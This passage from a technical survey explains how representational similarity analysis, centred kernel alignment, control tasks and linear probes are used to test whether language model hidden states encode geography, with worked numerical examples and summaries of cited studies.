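The researcher chooses the weights that bring these values closest to the squared distances on Earth for a training set of places, then calculates the correlation on other places. In the three-entry example, the weights 1, 1 and 0 remove the irrelevant entry and raise Spearman's correlation from −0.26 to 0.43. The correlation does not reach 1 because latitude and longitude make a flat map, on which Tokyo and New York are the pair furthest apart, unlike on Earth.

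Reweighted RSA is a restricted form of the structural probe. Its table of weights B is nonzero only on the diagonal, so it can strengthen or weaken each entry of a hidden state but cannot combine entries. If latitude is spread over many entries that also carry other information, no set of weights will isolate it. *Metric Learning Encoding Models* (2024) derives both RSA and its reweighted version as special cases of learning a distance.

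Fitting weights brings back the risk of overfitting. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to reweight the features of vision models to match brain responses to 55 scenes, which form 1,485 pairs. The researchers first compressed each set of features to 40 principal components, because several thousand weights were far too many to fit on about a thousand training pairs. The reweighted components still predicted people's ratings of the scenes worse than the unweighted ones, and the researchers consider the attempt unsuccessful. A set of 55 cities would also have too few pairs to fit thousands of weights.

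A better fit also gives little evidence about which explanation is right. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a regression learned the weights from training items. The learned weights improved the match on held-out items for both the true features and the rival set, but didn't consistently make it easier to tell the two apart. In geography, reweighting might raise the score of the hypothesis that hidden states encode language regions as much as it raises the score of the hypothesis that they encode coordinates.

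### Shared countries, languages and other confounds

A significant correlation is easy to get. In the simulated brain data from Nili and colleagues, all but one of the candidate matrices were significantly related to the data, including some with very small correlations. The label-shuffling test only rules out that the hidden states are unrelated to distance. A model whose hidden states encode only each city's country would pass, because cities in the same country are usually close together. So would a model that groups places by language, or one that gives frequently mentioned cities similar hidden states, if many of those cities are in Europe.

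Partial correlation estimates how much of the relation remains after removing what a third matrix can explain. The third matrix might contain 0 for pairs in the same country and 1 for all others. If r_HE is the correlation between hidden-state distances and Earth distances, and r_HC and r_EC are the correlations of each with the country matrix, then:

r_HE·C = (r_HE − r_HC · r_EC) / √((1 − r_HC²)(1 − r_EC²))

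Suppose r_HE is 0.40, r_HC is 0.50 and r_EC is 0.60. The numerator is 0.40 − 0.30 and the denominator is √(0.75 × 0.64), so the partial correlation is 0.14. Most of the apparent match with the map came from country membership. Spearman's correlation uses the same calculation with ranks in place of distances.

Partial correlation can also remove too much. Countries are regions of the map, so controlling for a matrix of country membership would remove some geographic information and lower the score of a model that has a map. If the third matrix captures the confound badly, some of the confound remains. For example, a matrix that counts only identical official languages as similar would treat Portuguese and Spanish as unrelated, so it would not fully control for language.

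Researchers have other ways to separate a distance effect from its companions:

- *Distributed cognitive maps reflecting real distances between places and views* put several matrices into one regression. It predicted distances between brain responses to images of places from the physical distances, while also including how much the images differed in texture and in visible landmarks.
- Mur and colleagues repeated their correlation within categories. It was 0.34 among pairs of animate objects and 0.19 among pairs of inanimate ones, so the overall 0.39 was not just a matter of telling animate from inanimate. The geographic equivalent would use only pairs of cities in the same country.
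- *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* compared five candidate matrices for numbers. One contained only category membership, two contained only numerical distance, and two combined them.
- *From Associations to Activations* (2026) corrected for word frequency before calculating any similarities. It compared hidden states with the word associations that language models produce, after adjusting the association counts for how common the words were.

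In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) had 40 people pick the odd one out from sets of three German nouns, covering all 9,880 possible sets from 40 nouns. They used these choices to calculate a distance for every pair of nouns. These distances correlated with the distances between word vectors at 0.53 for Word2Vec, 0.37 for BERT-Large and 0.14 for GPT-2.

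They suspected the property was concreteness, the difference between words like "table" and words like "justice". They asked the same people to rate the nouns for concreteness and built a matrix from the differences in rating. With word frequency, length and spelling controlled for, the human distances correlated with this matrix at 0.53. For the models, the partial correlations ranged from 0.30 for fastText, another set of static vectors, to an insignificant 0.06 for GPT-2.

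Iaia and colleagues measured how much concreteness contributed to the match between people and models by removing it from the word vectors, rather than by using partial correlation. They trained a ridge regression on several hundred other words to predict word vectors from concreteness, subtracted its predictions from the vectors of the 40 nouns, and ran RSA again. The correlations with the human distances fell by 20.6% on average. Removing frequency, length or spelling changed them by less than 7.6%.

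They conclude that concreteness critically drives the alignment. It was the largest influence they tested, but about four fifths of the correlation remained after they removed the effect of concreteness. They had also chosen the nouns to include very concrete and very abstract words. A property that varies widely among the chosen items has more influence on the distances between them, so a different list of nouns might have given a different figure. Likewise, a list with cities from every continent mainly tests whether the hidden states separate continents, while a list of French towns tests much finer distinctions.

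Chen and colleagues report no controls of this kind. Their items were countries, so shared country membership cannot explain their τ of 0.21. But neighbouring countries often share a language, and the inputs contained city and district names in their original spelling. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the similarity of Spanish place names across Latin America.

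## What can representational similarity analysis show about layers and models?

Chen and colleagues computed their average τ of 0.21 for countries from GPT-Neo's last layer alone, although they fitted linear probes to every layer. Their results therefore cannot show whether the distances between countries matched the map better halfway through the network. RSA is well suited to comparing layers because it can score any layer of any model.

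### One table for every layer

Researchers cannot compare the hidden states of two models number by number. The widths may differ, as with Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 numbers per token, and GPT-Neo, which has 2,048. Even if the widths matched, the 17th number in one model need not correspond to the 17th in another, because training starts from random weights. Two layers of one model have the same width, but the later layer may hold the same information along different directions.

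Dissimilarity matrices avoid the problem. For the same 100 countries, every layer of every model gives a table of 4,950 pairwise distances, and the entry for Peru and Chile has the same meaning in every table.

However, two sets of representations can have matching distance tables without using the same directions. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) tests for shared directions by training a linear probe on a model's representations of one language and applying it, without refitting, to those of another. The probe transfers only if the model uses the same directions for both languages. Similarly, two layers could have identical tables of distances between cities, but a latitude probe trained on one would fail on the other if the second layer's map is rotated relative to the first.

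### Three comparisons

Comparing each layer with the map shows where in the network the distances between hidden states most resemble distances on Earth. The places, their names and the map are the same for every layer, so differences between layers' scores are easier to interpret than any single score.

RSA can compare layers with one another without using a map. If layers 10 to 20 give almost the same table and layer 21 gives a different one, the network rearranges the places at layer 21, but the comparison doesn't show whether the change is related to geography. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of RSA to compare layers. It compared the first and higher layers of four language models with each other and with the brain activity of people reading a story, and found surprisingly strong differences between the models.

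Comparing two models shows whether they arrange the places alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) uses such comparisons to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared structure, even across text and images. But similarity between models isn't evidence of accuracy. If two models both place Portugal closer to Brazil than to Poland because Portugal and Brazil share a language, their arrangements are similar but geographically wrong.

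Agreement between models can also depend on scale. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of RSA that can vary the emphasis on near neighbours, and found that open-weight models align strongly overall but more weakly within local neighbourhoods. The study compared sentences, but if the same holds for places, two models might represent continents similarly while differing on the towns of one province.

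### Centred kernel alignment

Many comparisons between networks use a close relative of RSA called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. It works with similarities instead of distances. Let X hold the hidden states of n places in one layer, with one row per place and the mean of each column subtracted, and let Y hold the hidden states of the same places in another layer or model. Then:

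K = XXᵀ, L = YYᵀ

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is positive when places i and j differ from the average place in a similar direction and negative when they differ in opposite directions. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the hidden states does not change CKA. It does not change RSA either if RSA uses Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows. Stretching some directions more than others can change both. Suppose one layer contains two uncorrelated map coordinates with equal spread, and another layer contains the same coordinates with the second one stretched tenfold. A linear probe without a penalty recovers both coordinates equally well from either layer, but the CKA between the layers is 0.71.

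*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that canonical correlation analysis, an older method, does ignore such stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this makes a measure useless when hidden states have at least as many entries as there are items. With 100 countries and 4,096 entries, any such measure would give practically every pair of layers the same score. In their tests on image networks, CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, while the older measures failed.

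CKA has a related weakness. If both sets of hidden states are random numbers with p entries per place, the expected score for n places is about p/(p + n) instead of 0. With 4,096 entries, that is 0.98 for 100 countries and 0.45 for 5,000 places. This happens because a place's product with itself, on the diagonal of each table, is much larger than its products with other places, so any two tables look alike. Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator for the quantity in CKA's numerator, which researchers with few places and wide hidden states need.

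### Models that share a map but not a shape

The most detailed comparison of this kind that uses places is in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Core Francisco Park trained small six-layer transformers from scratch on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as random ID numbers. Some networks learned one task, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or the compass direction from one to another.

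Networks could not learn one of the seven tasks, deciding whether two line segments cross, when trained on it alone. For the other six, linear probes recovered the coordinates with an R² close to 1, but the CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. Networks trained on distance differed most from the others. Their representations of the cities formed thread-like shapes, while those of networks trained on angles formed a smooth sheet. Even networks trained on the same task from different random starts varied considerably. The bias described above barely affects these figures, because Park used 256 numbers per city and roughly 4,500 cities, so random hidden states would have a CKA of only about 0.05.

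Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike. All pairs scored above 0.84, including pairs with no task in common. So high probe scores in two models do not imply that the models arrange places similarly, because the directions the probe ignores can differ completely. Park writes that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

Few researchers have made these comparisons for places in ordinary language models. *The Culture Within* (2026) comes closest. It takes the cosine distances between 75 countries at one layer each of a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, and correlates the 2,775 pairwise distances across models. It also compares distances within world regions with distances between them. For 43 countries, it correlates the distances at every layer with differences in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, before and after removing the effect of geography.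 Geography is a confound here because neighbouring countries often have similar values. The same layer-by-layer correlation would be easy to compute with distances in kilometres instead of survey differences. The paper cautions that its distances describe how a model groups countries, not whether the grouping is correct.

### Word associations, layer by layer

RSA across layers is better developed for ordinary words. *From Associations to Activations* tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 English nouns. In a forced-choice task, each model picked the two words most related to a given word from a list of 16. In a free-association task, it named five related words. Over 17.5 million trials, the tasks produced two tables of word similarity for each model, based only on its answers. The researchers then correlated these tables with the similarities between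 hidden states at every layer.

| Reference table | Average correlation with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText (static word vectors) | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The agreement between models is stronger than the agreement between a model's hidden states and its own answers. This is consistent with a shared structure, although these models also train on similar text. The researchers suggest that free association did worse because its answers are spread over an open vocabulary, so two words rarely share an answer.

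The layer that best matched forced choice depended on the input. The match peaked about 30% of the way through the network when the word appeared in a question about its meaning or in the task instructions, and about 72% of the way through when the researchers averaged the word's hidden state over 50 ordinary sentences. A claim that geography is strongest in a certain layer would also need to be checked with different inputs, since the peak may depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

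### Following a table through training

RSA can also compare a model with earlier versions of itself. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) examined the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, in 153 saved versions of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, another open model. They compared the distances between words in each version with several tables, including human similarity ratings and a table that gives two words a distance of 0 if they are the same part of speech and 1 otherwise.

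In Pythia, the match with most of the grammatical tables peaked after about 15% of training and then settled at a slightly lower level, but the embeddings kept changing long afterwards. Papadimitriou and Prince also compared each checkpoint with the finished model and found that frequent words reached their final arrangement sooner. Only the 100 most frequent words lost all trace of their random starting values. Most place names are rarer than these, so some of the distance between two names in the embedding table may be left over from initialisation. Hidden states after several layers are probably less affected, but nobody has checked this for places.

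In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three invented languages and tracked two competing tables. In the simplest language, the model has to map an input such as "dark red, small circle" with an ID number to the label "red circle". One table gives the number of properties that two inputs share, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue star. The other records only whether two inputs have the same label, so all inputs with different labels are equally far apart.

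Early in training, the hidden states matched the shared-property table, with correlations close to 1 for some networks. Later, that match weakened and the hidden states matched the label table more closely, most clearly in the larger networks. A map could weaken in the same way if a model learned to give every city its own distinct answer. But these networks trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas a large language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and the researchers leave open whether the result carries over.

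### When RSA and probe accuracy follow different curves

Zhao and colleagues also found that the label structure was generally strongest near the output, while shared properties could remain visible in earlier layers. This is one reason an RSA curve can fall in late layers while probe accuracy stays high.

To see why, take again the bell-shaped cloud of places whose hidden states hold both map coordinates plus one unrelated entry, and let only the spread of that entry change from layer to layer:

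| Layer | Spread of unrelated entry (coordinates = 1) | Probe R² | Correlation of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Late | 3 | 1 | 0.16 |

RSA shows a clear peak in the middle layer because geography accounts for the largest share of the total variation there, although the geographic information is identical in every layer. This share differs from what the probe measures, but it may still matter, since a property that dominates the distances between representations probably plays a large part in what the network does at that layer.

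If probe accuracy and RSA scores rise together across layers, the simplest explanation is that the layers are building up geographic information and giving it more weight. If probe accuracy stays level while RSA falls, the information is still there but other content makes up more of the representation. This could have happened in GPT-Neo's last layer, which has to prepare the next word, so Chen and colleagues may have measured RSA where it was low. If RSA is high but the probe does poorly, the problem is probably with the probe, such as too few training places or a longitude target that jumps at the 180th meridian. If both fall, the layer may have lost the information or changed it into a form that neither method detects.

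As with probes, a researcher should choose the best layer with one set of places and report its score for another.

### Oversized entries and the choice of distance

A few entries of a hidden state are often far larger than the rest. Subtracting the average hidden state, as *From Associations to Activations* does, removes an entry that is equally large for every place, but it doesn't help with a large entry that varies a lot between places.

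Papadimitriou and Prince used the Spearman distance, which is 1 minus the rank correlation between the entries of two hidden states. If two places have the hidden states (50, 1, 2, 3) and (50, 3, 2, 1), their Spearman distance is 0.8, but their cosine distance is only 0.002 because the 50 is so much larger than the other entries. The Spearman distance uses only the order of the entries, so it treats the 50 as just the highest rank. They cite evidence that oversized entries distort other distances but have little influence on a model's output. When they repeated their comparisons with human ratings using cosine and Euclidean distance, the results were nearly identical, as were Chen and colleagues' results for countries.

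Different distances do not always measure the same thing. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared them with human judgments and found that cosine reflects how similar two concepts are, while Spearman correlation also reflects how strongly people associate them. Spearman distance also changes when the hidden states are rotated, because rotation mixes their entries. This is a disadvantage when comparing two models whose entries have no common meaning.

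### How high could the score be?

In brain research, RSA scores come with a noise ceiling. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) calculates it by correlating each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average matrix of everyone else. If these correlations are only 0.3, no model can be expected to score much higher.

A language model gives the same hidden states each time it runs on the same input, so it has no such noise to measure, and studies of language models usually don't report a ceiling. This makes a τ of 0.21 hard to judge. A perfect score would require the distances between hidden states to depend on geography alone, but a city's hidden state must also carry information about its language, size and fame. For the same reason, Papadimitriou and Prince did not expect high scores from tables based on one grammatical property, and they recommend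 interpreting the scores only relative to each other.

A practical substitute would be to put the same places into several prompts, treat each prompt as a brain study treats a participant, and measure how well the resulting matrices agree. This would show how much the results in the table depend on the prompts' wording. Other models can also serve as a reference, but their agreement of 0.74 on nouns reflects everything they share, so it is not a ceiling for geography.

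### A cosine that is high for unrelated tables

The formula that compares the two tables can also cause errors. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared 21 language models with vectors built from Wikidata, a large database of facts. They calculated the Euclidean distances between 20,000 words in each representation, flattened the two tables into lists and took the cosine between them without subtracting the means.

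In the four-city example with the unrelated third entry, the hidden-state distances and Earth distances have a Spearman correlation of −0.26 and a Pearson correlation of −0.09, but their plain cosine similarity is 0.80. The cosine is high because all distances are positive, so the two lists point in roughly the same direction whatever they contain.

In general, if c₁ and c₂ are the standard deviations of the two lists divided by their means, and r is the Pearson correlation, then:

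cosine = (1 + r·c₁c₂) / √((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²))

Two unrelated distance tables have a cosine similarity of 0.96 if the distances in each vary by 20% around their mean. The score can also rise when the match has not improved. If the variation in one table shrinks from 40% to 10% while the other stays at 20%, the cosine between unrelated tables rises from 0.91 to 0.98. Distances between longer vectors tend to vary less, and larger models have longer hidden states, so this effect alone could make the score rise with model size.

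Most of the evidence in Christiansen and colleagues does not depend on this formula. Their main test fits the best rotation and scaling from a model's word vectors to the Wikidata vectors, then checks whether held-out words land near their counterparts. When they tested OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on names of world cities, the right city was among the 50 nearest for 37 to 47% of the names, depending on which Wikidata vectors they used. The RSA scores appear only in the supplement. Subtracting the mean from each list before taking the cosine would have fixed them, because that gives the Pearson correlation.

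## Could the probe be supplying the geography itself?

A linear probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights for latitude alone, which Gurnee and Tegmark warn is enough for substantial memorisation. The probe could store the locations of individual places. It could also learn where each country lies from the training labels, in which case the hidden states would only need to encode that Turku is in Finland. Testing on new places guards fairly well against stored locations but not against learned countries, because the probe could place a new Finnish town using what it learned from other Finnish towns in training.

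### A latitude probe for a model without a map

The example with Denmark, Tunisia and Kenya showed that the right weights can turn country membership into latitude. Ridge regression finds such weights by itself. Suppose that hidden states again have one entry per country, this time for Finland, Italy and Peru. The training set has two cities per country, with latitudes rounded to whole degrees:

| City | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Latitude |
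|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Oulu | 1 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Milan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Naples | 0 | 1 | 0 | 41 |
| Lima | 0 | 0 | 1 | −12 |
| Piura | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The weights come from the ridge regression formula, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. No city is in two countries, so AᵀA has 2, the number of cities per country, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. AᵀY holds the sum of each country's latitudes: 125, 86 and −17. With λ = 0, each weight is that sum divided by 2, which is the country's mean latitude: 62.5, 43 and −8.5.

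Turku, Rome and Cusco lie at latitudes of about 60, 42 and −14 degrees. The probe places them at 62.5, 43 and −8.5, with an R² of 0.99. If someone relabelled the training cities so that Finland lay on the equator and Peru in the Arctic, a probe trained on the same hidden states would fit the new latitudes just as well.

Real hidden states don't reserve an entry for each country, but the argument needs only a separate direction for each. If these directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ have length 1 and are at right angles, and the countries' mean latitudes are φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, the probe's weights can be:

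w = φ₁v₁ + φ₂v₂ + φ₃v₃

For a place in Finland, the hidden state is v₁ plus other content. If the other content is orthogonal to all three directions, the weighted sum w·h is φ₁, Finland's mean latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark expect language models to have nearly orthogonal features for country membership. The effect is large enough to matter, since Barenholtz's predictor scored higher than any of the Llama-2 probes using only the mean position of each place's true country.

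### Control tasks and selectivity

The standard check for whether a probe is memorising comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then built a control task by giving each distinct word a random label and using that label wherever the word occurred. For example, if "river" was assigned the adverb label, it was labelled an adverb every time it appeared. A probe can only learn this task by recognising each word and memorising its label.

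Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its advantage on the real task could therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. Using fewer hidden units, training on fewer examples or penalising large weights did help, but only at some settings.

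Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, cautions that low selectivity does not show that a property is absent, because the probe may have used either the property or a spurious regularity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind control tasks. Its method, which uses a prompt to extract a property from a model, got 74% of the random labels right, although other tests in the study suggested that it learned less by itself than ordinary probes. Part of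 the success on a control task may therefore come from the model's representations.

### Control tasks for places

Control tasks need some changes to work for geography. Most words in the part-of-speech test set also occur in the training set, so memorising their labels helps the probe at test time. But a list of cities contains each city only once. If a researcher shuffles the coordinates, nothing the probe memorises about the training cities helps with a new one, and even a very flexible probe can only guess.

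Liétard and colleagues ran controls of this kind, shuffling the targets ten times and averaging the results. On whether two countries share a border, control accuracy was between 49% and 52% for every model, which is about chance. The selectivity of 0.30 to 0.37 is therefore just the accuracy above chance, and gives little idea of how much the probe could have learned by itself.

A harder control would assign random targets to groups, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does in a study of reasoning models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a written chain of reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when the researchers insert it elsewhere. Since states from early in the chain succeed more often, a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same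 position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, so they detected more than position.

In geography, countries would take the place of positions. The first control would move each country to a random point on the globe and give all its cities that location. The probe for Finland, Italy and Peru would score as well on this control as on the real task, which would expose the problem. The second control would shuffle the coordinates among the cities within each country. If the real score were clearly higher than the score on this control, the hidden states would have to contain some information about where a city lies within its country.

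However, a model with a real map might also do well on the first control, because a probe with thousands of weights can probably use that map to tell countries apart and assign each a new location. The control is therefore informative only if the probe scores poorly on the random world and well on the real one.

### Probe error reduction

For coordinates, an error in kilometres replaces accuracy, and it is easier to interpret as a ratio. Liétard and colleagues define probe error reduction as:

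PER = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

If a probe misses by 4,000 km on average with the true coordinates and by 9,000 km with shuffled ones, its PER is 1 − 4,000/9,000, or 0.56. A perfect probe would score 1, and a probe that does no better with the true coordinates than with shuffled ones would score 0. BERT-Large's linear probe for cities scored 0.555, and GPT-2's scored 0.364, the lowest.

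The ratio can mislead when the control is unusually bad. When predicting country populations, GPT-2's linear probe had the highest PER of the six models, 0.372, although its errors were the largest. Its control errors were larger still. A probe that overfits shuffled targets can do worse than a constant guess, and the PER then overstates how well the real probe does. Reporting the error in kilometres next to the PER would reveal such cases.

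### How many bits the probe needs

Another approach measures how much effort it takes to reach a probe's accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the hidden states. Only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Alice only has to send what the probe fails to predict. But Bob needs the probe too, so the bits used to send it also count toward the length of the message.

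Voita and Titov calculate this length in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it removes parts of the probe that take more bits to describe than they save. With the online code, the weights are never sent. The sender transmits a small block of labels, the sender and receiver each train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block in fewer bits.

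Suppose Alice has to tell Bob which of eight world regions each of 32 cities is in. Without a probe, each city takes 3 bits, or 96 in total. Alice sends the first 8 cities this way, using 24 bits, and a probe is trained on them. If the probe gives the correct region a probability of one half, the next 8 cities take 1 bit each. If the retrained probe gives the correct region a probability of 0.9, the last 16 take about 0.15 bits each. The whole message then takes about 34 bits. If each city were assigned a random region, the probe would not help and the message would still take 96 bits.

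Voita and Titov compared real and random labels on the part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The description lengths are for the variational code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Length, real (kbit) | Length, random (kbit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

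At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels, but its description length for them was more than one and a half times as long as for the real labels. Across 10 probe designs at that layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels in 8, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all 10. The probes for real labels also shrank more. At layer 1, their two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units, compared with 272 and 260 for the random labels.

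Description length could also help show whether the hidden states contain a map or only country membership. If they contain only country membership, the probe has to learn a separate location for each country, and learning where Italy is does not reduce the number of bits needed to encode Finland's location. If they contain a map, a few countries are enough to determine the probe's weights, and the rest take few additional bits. A researcher could encode the countries one after another and see whether the number of bits per new country falls.

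### The argument for using the best probe

Selectivity favours restrained probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Suppose that places fall equally into four regions, so H(T) is 2 bits. A linear probe reduces the uncertainty about new places to 0.8 bits, and an MLP reduces it to 0.5. No probe can, on average, leave less uncertainty than H(T | R). The linear probe therefore shows that the hidden states contain at least 1.2 bits about the region, and the MLP, as the better probe, gives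 a closer estimate of at least 1.5 bits.

Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between the representation encoding the property and the probe learning the task a "false dichotomy". They also object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity rewards probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is a large part of knowing a language. This objection is weaker for geography, where the question is whether the language model or the probe did the memorising.

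The argument also implies, as Pimentel and colleagues accept, that if no two sentences produce identical hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly the same information about any property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore be as accurate on one language model as on another, and its success would not show how either represents Lyon. They conclude that probing should measure how easily a probe can extract a property and that this requires a rigorous definition of ease, but they do not offer one. Voita and Titov's description length is one candidate.

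One recommendation for language models is to measure how much more information a representation gives than a simple baseline does. When the baseline was fixed word vectors, BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages.

### Probes on a few principal components

A more direct way to prevent memorising is to give the probe fewer weights. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on principal components, using 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights than their full probes. A probe with a few dozen weights can memorise little about some 32,000 training places. The first several components mostly separated types of place, such as cities and landmarks, so a probe needed more than a few to recover coordinates. But it could recover the order of places with fewer components, and they infer that location is among the top dozen.

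This does much less to rule out country membership. In the example with Finland, Italy and Peru, the hidden states vary in only two dimensions, and a probe on two components would still reach an R² of 0.99. With 200 equally common countries, each with its own direction, there would be 199 equally strong components, and a dozen of them would recover only about 6% of the variation in latitude. The result is therefore evidence against a model that stores only a long list of unrelated countries, but not against one that also marks larger groups, such as Europe or Latin America, because features shared by thousands of places produce strong components.

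### Leaving out whole countries

If the probe learns countries' locations from its labels, it should fail on a country missing from those labels. In the three-country example, suppose we train the probe, with a constant term, on only Italy and Peru. It has no weight for Finland, so for every Finnish city it predicts the constant, a latitude of 17 degrees, halfway between the two countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this held-out region test by training probes that each left out one country, one US state or one New York borough. The table shows the average proximity error (lower is better). In each pair, the first number is for regions included in training and the second is for the same regions left out.

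| Model | World, by country | United States, by state | New York, by borough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.144 → 0.192 | 0.331 → 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 → 0.156 | 0.144 → 0.189 | 0.319 → 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 → 0.164 | 0.121 → 0.188 | 0.262 → 0.433 |

For the 70B model, the error on the world map more than doubled but stayed far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Larger models scored higher on random splits but not clearly higher on missing countries.

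Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, however. A probe that knows nothing about a country can still answer with the middle of the map. If places lie evenly over a round, flat map and the other predictions are accurate, always answering the centre gives a proximity error of about 0.29. The world and US results beat that too, but the New York results do not. (The comparison is rough, since real places cluster and a missing region shifts the centre of the rest.)

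When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the held-out countries generally appeared in the right direction but at the wrong position. They take this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features in its own coordinate system, and that the probe memorises the conversion to latitude and longitude. But they say the test does not rule out membership features, because the model could have a hierarchy of them that doesn't follow national borders.

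The three-country example can be extended to show how such a hierarchy would behave. Add Sweden, at 60 degrees, to the training set, and give the hidden states a further entry that is 1 for every Nordic place. The probe trains on Sweden, Italy and Peru, with a constant and a very small ridge penalty. Ridge regression splits the credit for Sweden's latitude equally between the Swedish entry and the Nordic one, because two moderate weights cost less than one large weight:

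| Part of the probe | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant | 25.8 |
| Sweden | 17.1 |
| Nordic | 17.1 |
| Italy | 17.2 |
| Peru | −34.3 |

For a Finnish city, the probe adds the Nordic weight to the constant and predicts a latitude of 43 degrees. That is north of the training countries' average of 31.5, but about 20 degrees south of Finland. Gurnee and Tegmark's plots also show predictions in the right direction but the wrong position, and here the pattern appears although the model contains no coordinates.

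A real map could produce the same pattern. A ridge penalty pulls predictions towards the average, and if the map in the hidden states is curved, a linear probe fitted to the other countries is inaccurate at the edges. The test therefore rules out a model that represents only separate countries, but it cannot distinguish a map from a set of overlapping regions.

Leaving out a larger area removes more of these overlaps. Barenholtz found that, with whole continents left out, no representation, from word vectors to Llama-2, beat a constant guess. By contrast, when Gurnee and Tegmark left out a century of historical figures, the 70B model's error for the year of death rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Most missing centuries have a neighbour on each side, so the probe can interpolate, but it has to extrapolate to a missing Australia because there are no places beyond it.

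### Transfer between regions in 2026

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested linear probes on newer models. They wrote questions about wards (small electoral districts) in English cities, such as whether one ward is north of, close to or within another area. The probe used the average hidden state of a question's tokens to classify the question as being about direction, distance, topology (borders and containment) or one of their four combinations. They trained it on wards in one region and tested it on wards further north.

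| Models | Random split | Other region |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen3 models | 99.95–99.98% | 75.7–75.9% |
| Three Mistral models | 53–58% | 38–42% |

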